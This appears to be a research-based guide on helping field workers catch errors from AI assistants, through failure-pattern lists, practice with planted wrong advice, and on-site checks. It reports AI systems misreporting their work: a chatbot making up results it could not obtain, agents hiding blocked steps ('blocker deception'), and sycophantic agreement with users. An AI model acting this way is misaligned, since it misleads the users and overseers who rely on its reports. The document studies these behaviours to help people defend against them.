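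The two findings are compatible. Lessons can probably teach people where to expect errors, but people make better decisions only if they have a better way to get the answer. People and the AI were about equally good at spotting traffic lights, so knowing when to switch from one to the other helped. On the knowledge questions, people alone did 20 percentage points worse than the AI. Someone who correctly rejected the AI's answer still had three of the four options left, and a blind guess among them would be right only a third of the time.

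The same arithmetic applies to the gaps between medicines. The assistant in the example gets half of them right. A health worker who could guess the right gap only one time in five would do more harm by guessing than by following the assistant's answer. The worker needs to look the gap up or call someone who can. So a warning should always include something the worker can do instead, and an organisation that can't offer an alternative should consider blocking that type of question.

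None of these experiments measured the catch rate and false rejection rate of people doing their own jobs. The participants were mostly online workers judging pictures and short texts, with nothing serious at stake. A health worker or technician can probably learn a few patterns too, but nobody has shown that this helps them catch more errors in the field.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

An assistant's uneven abilities make it hard for users to learn its weak spots from experience. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how people react to errors on easy and hard tasks. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new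 diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

People who had seen the tool make one error in ten bid 27 cents on average for the chance to use it, those who had seen three bid 24 cents, and those who had seen five bid 21 cents. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference. At the success rates participants had seen, the chance to use the tool was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, so its value fell by 20 cents while the bids fell by only six. The bids don't measure trust alone, because success also depended on how well participants wrote their instructions, but they suggest that people adjust too little when a tool fails often.

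The experiment measured people's willingness to use a tool but did not test whether they could find its mistakes. Anthis and colleagues suspect that people will accept odd failures if the pattern is easy to see, as it was here, and that scattered failures would put them off more, but they have not yet tested this. Either way, scattered failures are worse for field users because no list can describe them. If most of an assistant's errors are scattered, the organisation should focus on checks that work on any answer.

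A list of the assistant's common failures should also avoid words such as "complex" or "difficult", because a case that seems difficult to a nurse may be easy for the assistant, and vice versa. "Doses for children under 10 kilograms" is better because the nurse can tell at once whether it applies.

### When the assistant changes

An update can remove a failure pattern without anyone telling the users. Suppose a new model gets only three of the 60 medicine gaps wrong instead of 30. A health worker who had learned to reject those answers would now reject 57 correct ones to avoid three errors. If the worker had learned to look them up instead, the only loss would be time, which is another reason to advise users to look up such answers rather than distrust them.

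An update can also create a pattern of errors. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said that fixing one fault often caused others elsewhere. Models have also become more likely to guess in some versions and less likely in others.

An assistant's abilities also change, and it may not tell users when they ask for something it can't do. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 programming conversations from 2023 and 2024 with a chatbot that could only read and write text. In 450 of them, the user seemed to assume that it could do something else, such as open a web page, run code or remember an earlier conversation. The chatbot explicitly refused in only a minority of these conversations, and sometimes it made up a result. Among the most common requests, it refused least often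 where a result was easiest to fake. The researchers could only guess what users believed from what they typed, and many current assistants do have these abilities. But a technician who sends a link to a manual still needs to know whether the assistant on that phone can open it.

Current AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps, have a related problem. They sometimes fail to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls it "blocker deception". For example, an agent at a repair depot that can't open a pump's service history might return a tidy maintenance plan without saying so. To catch this, the technician would have to ask which records the plan is based on and look for a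 detail that could only have come from them, such as the date of the last repair.

OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. An organisation should therefore try to fix a pattern before asking users to remember it. Sometimes adding a line to the assistant's instructions or providing a better source document is enough. The list should include only the patterns that remain after such fixes.

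### A one-page list

The example below is for technicians who repair water pumps. The errors and figures are invented.

| When you ask about | Common error | What to do | Usually right about | Last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightening bolts in an aluminium housing | Gives the higher torque for steel | Use the figure in the maker's manual | Bolts in a steel housing | 14 of 30 wrong |
| Wire colours on motors made before 2005 | Applies the current colour code | Trace each wire with a meter before connecting it | Newer motors | 10 of 30 wrong |
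| A photo of a pressure gauge with a needle | Misreads a needle between two marks | Read the gauge yourself and type in the number | Digital displays | 12 of 36 wrong |

The top of the page should list the assistant's name and version, the date of the last test, an expiry date and a person to call. It should also state what the assistant can't do, such as open links or see previous jobs. The page should end with a reminder that the assistant also makes errors that aren't listed.

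The first column describes the question, because the user has to recognise the case before knowing whether the answer is wrong. The fourth column is meant to prevent the overreach that Stringham and colleagues saw in their participants. It's better to write out the patterns than to let users infer them from examples. When Mozannar and an earlier team had participants infer them, only half described the patterns correctly, and that half performed better than the rest.

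No study has established how many patterns a person can use. Mozannar and colleagues taught seven patterns for the knowledge questions. Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions be simple, give people something to act on, and cover only common or serious failures. A list of five to seven lines, with the most harmful errors first, is a sensible start.

Before handing out the list, the organisation should test it by giving a few users a mixture of right and wrong answers, some within the listed patterns and some outside them. With the list, users should catch more of the errors that fit the patterns. If they catch fewer of the other errors, they have started to treat unlisted topics as safe.

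Users can suggest new lines, but the Nigerian workers reported almost none of the wrong recommendations they received, so an expert also needs to mark a fresh sample of answers from time to time.

The organisation should repeat the tests whenever the model, its instructions or its source documents change, and before the expiry date even if no change is known, because a supplier may update a model without notice. It can remove a line from the card once the error ratio drops below a threshold it chose in advance. The retest has to be large enough to justify this, because an assistant that makes no errors in 30 answers could still be wrong about 10% of the time, and one that makes none in 60 could be wrong about 5% of the time. A 10% error rate may be acceptable for gauge photos, where the technician can see the needle, but not for wiring. If the expiry date passes without a retest, lines about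 minor errors should lapse, while lines about dangerous ones should stay until a retest justifies removing them. When the organisation removes a line, someone has to tell the users and collect the old cards, because laminated cards can easily stay in use after the model has changed.

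## Training users through courses and practice on wrong advice

A technician may know that the assistant misreads pressure gauges and still accept a wrong reading at the end of a long day. Training is supposed to get users to act on what they know. Courses explain how AI assistants work and fail. In practice sessions, trainees are given wrong answers and then find out which ones they accepted. Courses are easier to run, but there is little evidence that they help people catch errors.

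### The trial of AI-trained physicians

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. The results appeared in NEJM AI as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual sources. Half of the physicians saw the model's original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

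Physicians with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those with altered ones. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 20. Physicians with unaltered recommendations ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with altered ones.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with unaltered advice. If that group did as well as the other on those three cases, its score on the altered ones follows from

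(84.9 + x) / 2 = 73.3, so x = 61.7%

That is 23 points below the other group. The same calculation for the top diagnosis also gives about 62%, a loss of 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the participants who didn't consult it lost nothing on the altered cases, those who did lost about 41 points on the top diagnosis.

Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the result shows that automation bias can persist after 20 hours of training, but not whether the training reduced it. Untrained physicians might have done much worse, or no worse.

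The trial also had no group working without an assistant, which makes the 14-point gap harder to interpret. The comparison group had unaltered advice on every case, so even a physician who spotted all three errors and worked those cases out alone would have had less help. A companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how much that help can be worth. Among the 58 trained Pakistani physicians who completed it, those with access to a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Doubling the 14-point gap in the first trial gives a loss of 28 points on the altered cases, so the wrong advice may have done little more than cancel the benefit of having the model. Score levels differ too much between the trials to be sure of this.

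The companion trial had no untrained group either. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier American trial, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning. The course may not explain the better result in Pakistan, because the doctors in the two trials worked in different countries and started from different levels. Even after the course, physicians with access to the model scored 11.5 points lower than the model working alone, so they must have rejected some of its right answers or never elicited them.

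Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi and colleagues that wrong information from people has the same effect, and that distrusting everything an assistant says would be a mistake. The chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues supports the first point, because doctors were no more accurate when the advice was labeled as coming from a human expert. The second point follows from the figures above, since a physician in the companion trial would have lost far more by ignoring the model altogether than by using it. But users can learn which colleagues to double-check more easily than they can learn an assistant's weak spots.

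### What courses change

Some courses change how people question an assistant. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 pupils at a French middle school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they can be wrong and how to follow up a poor answer. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question to type, and half of these questions left out essential information.

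Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these incomplete questions, and the other pupils accepted 66.7%. When workshop pupils used an incomplete question, they followed it up 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answer was correct, and their final answers were modestly better. In the Oxford trial, users often left out a crucial symptom, so a course that gets people to complete their descriptions could prevent some of the assistant's errors.

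Part of the change was probably a general reluctance to accept questions, because the workshop pupils also accepted slightly fewer of the complete ones (74.4% against 79.2%). The four rates give a d′, a measure of how well pupils told the two kinds of question apart, of about 0.6 with the workshop and 0.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Workshop attendance depended on class timetables, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

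Other courses make people harder to persuade without necessarily making them better judges. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), 274 American adults either watched a video about the history of AI or played through a tutorial in the role of a language model in training. An AI then tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, hand over money for no stated cause or book a particular hotel. The tutorial cut the AI's odds of success by 42%. But the AI succeeded less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal. The experiment therefore measured something like a catch rate, but not a false rejection rate.

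Lectures on the limits of AI may leave people unable to tell when it has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students such a lecture and then a case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than the unchanged students did. A rule such as "stop when you feel the assistant swaying you" would therefore have interrupted two or three helpful changes for every harmful one. Since every student heard the lecture, the pilot can't show whether it made a difference.

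*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) tested whether people can learn to avoid triggering it. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in imaginary survival situations, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did this twice before training and twice after. Everyone watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. One group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts, while the other learned five rules for avoiding sycophancy, such as leaving out one's own assumptions, asking for criticism and asking for evidence.

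After the special training, the odds that the assistant would repeat a wrong item at exactly the place where the user had put it fell by about three quarters relative to the control group. But the training didn't significantly reduce the share of users' wrong items that reappeared somewhere in the assistant's list, and it didn't make the final rankings more accurate. On one measure, users and the assistant in the specially trained group also agreed more closely at the start, so some of the drop may have been a return to normal.

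In the experiment, people who began with a worse ranking got worse advice, and the more of their errors the assistant repeated, the worse their final ranking was. Similarly, a nurse who types "this looks like malaria, what dose?" may get the correct dose for the wrong disease. Teaching users to list their findings without including their guess takes a minute, but these results give little reason to expect that it will improve decisions by itself.

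Knowing a little about AI may be riskier than knowing nothing. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined this in a national security setting, where a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries did an identification task with a person or an AI as the decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to be averse to it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their grasp of it.

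The research measured what people already knew, without training them, so education or occupation may explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public, not soldiers on duty. Still, a one-hour introduction that mainly shows off what an assistant can do could plausibly move beginners from too much caution to too much trust. If there is only an hour, it would be better spent on the assistant's errors.

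Asking trainees how much they have learned won't reveal such a shift. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) found no correlation between computer science students' self-reported AI literacy and their reliance on AI. In the French school, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI did not reliably predict how they handled the chatbot.

### Practice with an aid that really fails

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential review of older automation research, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Even so, some kinds of practice have reduced it.

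Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared telling people that an automated aid can fail with letting them experience its failures. They had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check its diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid did fail during training, raising no alarm for two of ten faults. After each round, the experimenter told the students how well they had detected the faults. The other half practised with an aid that made no mistakes.

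In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. That fault was overlooked by 18% of the students who had met such misses in training and 80% of those who had only heard the warning. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, with 18% of the first group and 22% of the second overlooking it. The second group had apparently learned from the first miss what they had not learned from the warning.

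The last fault came with an alarm and a wrong diagnosis. The training made no difference, and 74% of all the students ordered the wrong repair. Practice on missing alarms had reduced omission errors but not commission errors. Practice on wrong diagnoses also seems to reduce only the kind of error it targets. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory in which trainees met wrong diagnoses instead of missing alarms. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they watched the system no more closely when the aid gave no alarm.

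A later experiment showed the same gap. Forty-five people each practised for three and a half hours with an aid that was fully reliable, one that missed faults or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure. Those who had practised with missed faults showed very strong automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, has more encouraging results for AI assistants, since most of their wrong answers are closer to a wrong diagnosis than to a missing alarm. The study used a newer version of the spacecraft simulation with 88 engineering students, who first had to pass a test in diagnosing faults without help. For half of the students, the aid's first diagnosis in the session was wrong. They could discover this because the alarm stayed red until they ordered the right repair. After five or twenty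 correct diagnoses, the aid gave every student a wrong one. Nine of the 44 students with no earlier failure followed it (20%), compared with two of the 44 who had received a wrong diagnosis earlier (5%).

All 88 students had heard that the aid was imperfect and that they should always check it, so the early failure had an effect that the warning had not. Students who experienced the early failure also looked at more of the readings they needed (97%, against 92% for the others), and they kept this up over the two hours of the longer sessions, even as their trust in the aid recovered.

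Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had looked at everything, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". A trainer who only watches whether trainees take a measurement would miss this error. It is better to have trainees write down the reading and what it should have been.

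These simulations had a short list of possible faults and a full set of instruments. An assistant built on a language model can be wrong in ways nobody has listed, and it can generate arguments for its answer.

### Practice with feedback on language models

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, show how much it matters to tell people whether the advice was right. In the third of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. They then received advice from GPT-4.5 on five of the questions, one per round. In the first four rounds, the model always defended the right answer for some students and always the wrong answer for others. In the fifth round, it argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence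 (95% on average). Half of the students learned the correct answer after every round. Some students had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint.

The table gives the share of students who abandoned their right answer in the fifth round.

| | After four rounds of right advice | After four rounds of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
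| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who had received four wrong answers became much warier if they were given feedback, but without feedback the assistant's record made no significant difference. Practice that includes many errors but never reveals them would probably achieve very little, as would ordinary experience in jobs where users rarely learn how a case turned out.

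Feedback had a less welcome effect on the students who had received good advice. The assistant persuaded two thirds of them to abandon a correct answer. Practice with an assistant that is nearly always right may therefore teach trainees to defer to it. Conversation was also far more persuasive than a hint, so people who will chat with their assistant at work should practise on conversations, not just printed answers.

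The students had mainly learned how far to trust the assistant in general. In the first experiment of the series, Jones and colleagues also tested whether students who received feedback could tell the assistant's right arguments from its wrong ones. On the questions they had been least sure of, the assistant persuaded 76% of students when it was right and 82% when it was wrong. Feedback had changed how readily they accepted its arguments, but their ability to tell right ones from wrong ones was still about zero.

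Students were better at telling right advice from wrong on subjects they felt sure about. The first conversation in the first two experiments concerned such a subject. In it, the model persuaded 84% of the students it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.8. The students had no experience with the assistant yet, so this ability must have come from what they already knew. Practice of this kind seems to add to subject knowledge rather than replace it. GPT-4.5 was also harder to resist than most assistants, because the researchers had told it to be as persuasive as possible.

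Longer practice can improve discrimination if there is a reliable clue to learn. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 adults watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's verdict on which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. They judged whether the verdict was correct and found out immediately. One version of the AI was overconfident. Participants accepted 62% of its wrong verdicts in the first ten rounds but only 19% in the last ten, when they also accepted 92% of its right ones. The final acceptance rates give a d′ of about 2.3. Most people finished all 50 rounds in less than ten minutes.

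The task was unusually favorable to learners. The numbers of dots were equal, so the stated confidence was the only clue, and anyone who used it perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. The wording of a confident error offers no such clue. Participants also struggled when the clue was counterintuitive: 44% failed to learn the pattern when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. Trainers should therefore pick clues that exist on site, such as a listed failure pattern or a reading that conflicts with the answer, and point out the counterintuitive ones instead of leaving trainees to discover them.

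Some training does more to calibrate people's confidence than to improve their judgement. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) examined people learning to recognise blast cells (immature blood cells) with the help of an AI's probability estimates. One group's confidence came to match its accuracy more closely, but its ability to tell blast cells from other cells improved little or no more than the other group's.

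None of these experiments trained people to catch an assistant's errors in their own jobs and then compared them with untrained colleagues on new cases. Even so, a review of AI in sepsis care, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, already advises training clinicians in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice. This is reasonable to try, given the results of the spacecraft simulations, but an organisation that does so should check whether the training helps its staff catch errors.

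### A practice session

In a session built on these findings, the trainee would reach an initial answer to each case, see the AI's advice, make a decision, and get feedback. This example is invented, and the sequence as a whole is untested.

A trainee technician inspects a water pump that runs but delivers too little water. Before seeing the AI's advice, the trainee writes down the most likely cause and the observation that points to it. The trainer can later use this answer to tell whether the advice misled the trainee or repeated a mistake the trainee had already made. Whether people should also write down their own answer first at work is a separate question.

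The assistant then blames a worn impeller, the rotating part that drives the water, and recommends replacing it. The trainee can ask the assistant questions, as on a real job. A current model may correct a seeded error when the trainee questions it, so the trainer needs to prepare replies in advance or use mistakes that the organisation's own assistant makes consistently.

Next, the trainee decides what to do and writes down the evidence for it, including any readings. In this case, somebody has swapped two wires of the three-phase motor, so the pump is turning backwards, though it still moves some water. An arrow on the housing shows the correct direction, so a technician who checks it can catch the error in seconds.

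The trainer immediately reveals whether the advice was right, shows the trainee the arrow and asks what was in the notes. A trainee who never looked at the arrow needs different feedback from one who looked and saw what they expected. Later in the session, the trainer presents the same complaint and advice, but this time the pump turns the right way and has a worn impeller. A trainee who has only learned to distrust the assistant will get this case wrong, and needs to hear so just as promptly.

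Because practice on one kind of failure did not carry over to another, the training should include at least one failure in every kind of help that the assistant gives. A session of 20 cases might contain six wrong statements, four dangerous omissions and ten sound answers, and would take an hour and 40 minutes at five minutes per case. Half of the advice in such a session is wrong, so the trainer should end by giving the assistant's real error rate. Ideally, the trainer would also go through the planted errors again, so that nobody remembers a false torque setting as a fact.

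### Testing whether the training works

To find out whether practice raises the catch rate, an organisation needs the comparison that the Pakistani trials lacked. With 120 users, for example, it could randomly assign 40 to the practice session, 40 to a lecture of the same length on how the assistant fails, and 40 to carry on as before until the trial ends. Comparing the first two groups shows whether practice works better than a lecture. If colleagues are likely to pass on what they learn, the organisation should randomly assign whole clinics or depots instead of individuals, which takes more people.

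Everyone then judges 20 new cases, ten with wrong advice and ten with sound advice. Reusing cases from the session would partly test memory. Some of the wrong advice should contain kinds of errors that came up in practice, and some should contain other kinds, to show how far the effect of practice extends. The test should draw each person's cases at random from a large pool. A few extra cases without advice would help separate the harm done by wrong advice from the effect of having no help. Scorers should not know which group a user was in.

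The earlier figure of about 170 errors per group, for detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%, assumes independent decisions. If the correlation between one person's ten decisions is 0.1, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

to about 320 decisions, or 32 people per group. Starting with 40 leaves some room for people who miss the retest, as pupils in the French school missed the test.

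The retest should come about three months later, again with new cases. Most of the experiments above tested people in the same session as the training, and the longest gap was a week, so they don't show how soon users would need a refresher.

Suppose the results look like this:

| Group | Catch rate | False rejection rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Lecture | 65% | 33% | 0.8 |
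| Practice with feedback | 65% | 22% | 1.2 |

The lecture and the practice session raise the catch rate equally, but only practice makes users better at telling wrong advice from right. The difference becomes clear at work, where most advice is right. If 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, users with either kind of training catch 15 more errors than users with none. They also reject more sound answers, 18 more after practice and 117 more after the lecture.

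## Choosing checks that users can carry out on site

A trained technician may rightly suspect an AI assistant's answer and still not know how to check it. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports that many survey respondents wanted to know exactly how to check a result. One of them objected that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI", but checking an answer can take less work than finding it.

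### When checking is easier than answering

A farm adviser sees pale, speckled bean leaves and does not know the cause. The assistant says spider mites caused the damage. The adviser might never have thought of mites, but can turn over a leaf and look for them with a hand lens.

This works because the answer has a consequence that the adviser can see. Many answers don't, and people don't always find it easier to check an answer than to solve the problem themselves. In a small pilot, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), all participants said they could solve the simple problems on their own, but only 86% felt able to verify a solution. For the most complex problems, 64% felt able to solve them and 59% felt able to verify a solution. Participants were rating their own ability, and the second gap is small, but an organisation shouldn't assume that its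 users can verify whatever the assistant tells them.

A check also has to be independent of the error. A careful clinician in Nairobi might have repeated the oxygen measurement with a second oximeter, got 95% again and become more confident that the assistant's warning was right. Only checking the assistant's normal range against another source, such as a table of values by altitude, could have exposed the error.

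### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making when

p × d × H > c

Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals an error if there is one, H is the harm the user avoids by catching it, and c is the time, money and attention the check takes. The left side is the harm the check prevents on average. The rule is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, and none of the studies here tested whether it helps field users make better decisions. But *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking becomes more worthwhile.

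Suppose an assistant tells a technician that a pump's motor has burnt out. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The assistant is wrong about this one time in ten, and replacing a good motor wastes $600. Testing the motor's windings with a meter takes ten minutes, costs $5 and reveals 80% of such errors:

0.10 × 0.80 × $600 = $48

The meter test prevents well over $5 of waste on average, which is more than it costs, so the technician should do it. Calling a senior engineer costs $40 of two people's time and would reveal 90% of the errors. The call prevents $54 of waste on average, so it would also be worth making if there were no meter.

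After the meter test, the call is worth much less. If the test agrees with the assistant, the chance that the motor is actually fine falls from 10% to about 2%:

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 0.022

The call would now prevent only about $12 of waste, so the technician should skip it. If the pump supplied a hospital and a wrong repair would do $6,000 of harm, the call would be worth about $117 and the technician should make it.

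The calculation leaves out false alarms, and a test with many of them can cost more than it saves. If the meter test also contradicted 5% of right answers, and each false alarm wasted $100 of work, the average test would cost $4.50 more.

Nobody can do these calculations with a patient waiting, and there is no agreed way to put a number on harm to a patient. The organisation should work through the assistant's common types of advice in advance and give users the conclusions. It can estimate p from its own tests of the assistant, and should use a higher value for cases that fit a known failure pattern.

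### Measurements, protocols and colleagues

A measurement is often the most independent check, because the reading comes from the machine or the patient. The user needs a working instrument, the skill to use it and some idea of what the reading should be.

The check must also be able to show that the assistant is wrong. Suppose the assistant blames a pump's low pressure on a dirty filter. If nine in ten pumps of that age have a dirty filter, a technician who opens the housing and finds one has very weak evidence that the assistant is right. Fitting a clean filter and running the pump is a better check, because the pressure will stay low if the real cause is a leak.

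Users can check a printed protocol for general facts that they can't measure on site, such as how long to wait between giving two medicines. They need to find the right page quickly and know that the edition is current. A protocol works well for checking doses, limits and sequences of steps. It is less useful for catching a wrong diagnosis, because a user who has accepted the diagnosis will turn to the wrong page.

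A colleague can help with cases that no protocol covers. The user should describe the findings before mentioning the assistant's answer, or the colleague may lean towards it too. This check takes two people's time, and the colleague's is usually scarcer. *ASHABot* (2024) describes a chatbot for community health workers in India. When the chatbot had no answer, the workers' supervisors supplied one, and they worried about the extra work and their accountability for the answers. If 100 field users each made two five-minute calls a day, senior staff would spend nearly 17 hours a day on the phone, so most organisations will have to save calls for serious decisions.

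### Cited sources

A source can make an answer much easier to check if the user reads it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested this with 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong on half of them. Some of the AI's responses gave only an answer, while others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The last column below gives d′, calculated from the published rates.

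| Added to the answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answer tended to look more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, but people who had sources still did little better than chance.

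Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source link. When the AI was wrong and had given sources, people who opened at least one found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who opened none. Across all questions with sources, those who clicked took about two minutes and the others about one. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful and done better anyway. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which users can't count on at work.

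People report more checking than this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify a language model's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The two groups of participants differ, but an organisation should still trust its click logs over a questionnaire.

A link is of little use to a field user with a weak signal. The assistant would do better to show the relevant passage from a manual stored on the phone. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people engage more with sources that open inside the answer. The user still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim and applies to this patient or machine. Most of the dermatology physicians who gave up correct answers had seen a source that seemed to support the wrong answer.

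### Explanations that users can check

Users often treat an explanation as a reason to stop checking. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

Sometimes, though, an explanation contains visible evidence of the error. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, one wrong response claimed that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained contradictions, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so other features of those questions may have contributed to the difference. Comparing the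 figures in an explanation with its conclusion takes seconds and needs no connection, but it can't catch an error that the assistant explains consistently.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations helped in one kind of task and perhaps hurt in another. University students solved either visual puzzles, finding the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, or verbal logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was wrong on four of ten questions in each task. Cohen and colleagues measured how often students rejected the AI's wrong answers and chose the right ones.

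In the visual puzzles, people who read a language model's explanation recovered from 16.2% of the errors, the lowest rate of any group. Those who saw the AI's probability for each possible answer recovered from 37.5%. With 20 people in each group, these differences were not statistically significant. In the verbal questions, people who read explanations had the highest recovery rate, 47.5%, against 27.5% for those who saw only the answer. They also agreed with more of the right answers (89.2% against 62.5%), so the explanations had not simply made them more suspicious.

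The difference may depend on whether people could compare the explanation with the evidence. A verbal logic question contains the whole argument in writing, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against it. An explanation of a visual puzzle describes shapes in words, which the reader has to turn back into shapes to check it. Cohen and colleagues offer a similar account, but they used different AI models in the two tasks, and the quality of the explanations may also have differed.

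If this account is right, an explanation is worth reading when it refers to something the user can inspect. A technician can check "The bearing is worn, because the shaft moves when you push it sideways" by pushing the shaft, but "The bearing is worn, because this kind of vibration usually indicates wear" provides no such test. An organisation could instruct its assistant to include in every answer an observation that would prove the answer wrong. This exact instruction is untested, but a review of about 50 papers by Microsoft (2024) lists explanations designed for verification among the methods that reduce overreliance.

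The wording needs testing with the people who will read it. *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) examined how community health workers in rural India understood explanations of AI diagnoses. *We Are Tired of Explaining* reports that even simple visual explanations were widely misinterpreted.

### Stated probabilities

Some assistants give a probability that their answer is right. This number may help users decide which answers to check, but it is not itself a check, because it comes from the same system as the answer.

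Users don't agree on what a chatbot's confidence score means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans who used chatbots. Some took a confidence of 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". In their later experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels slightly changed how people viewed the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right.

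More detailed uncertainty scores don't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. People who saw a score for each word agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no scores. People who saw a score for each step of the reasoning did less of their own checking, such as searching the web. A single score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but did not increase agreement. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. The researchers deliberately kept the model's typical overconfidence, so less overconfident scores might have helped more.

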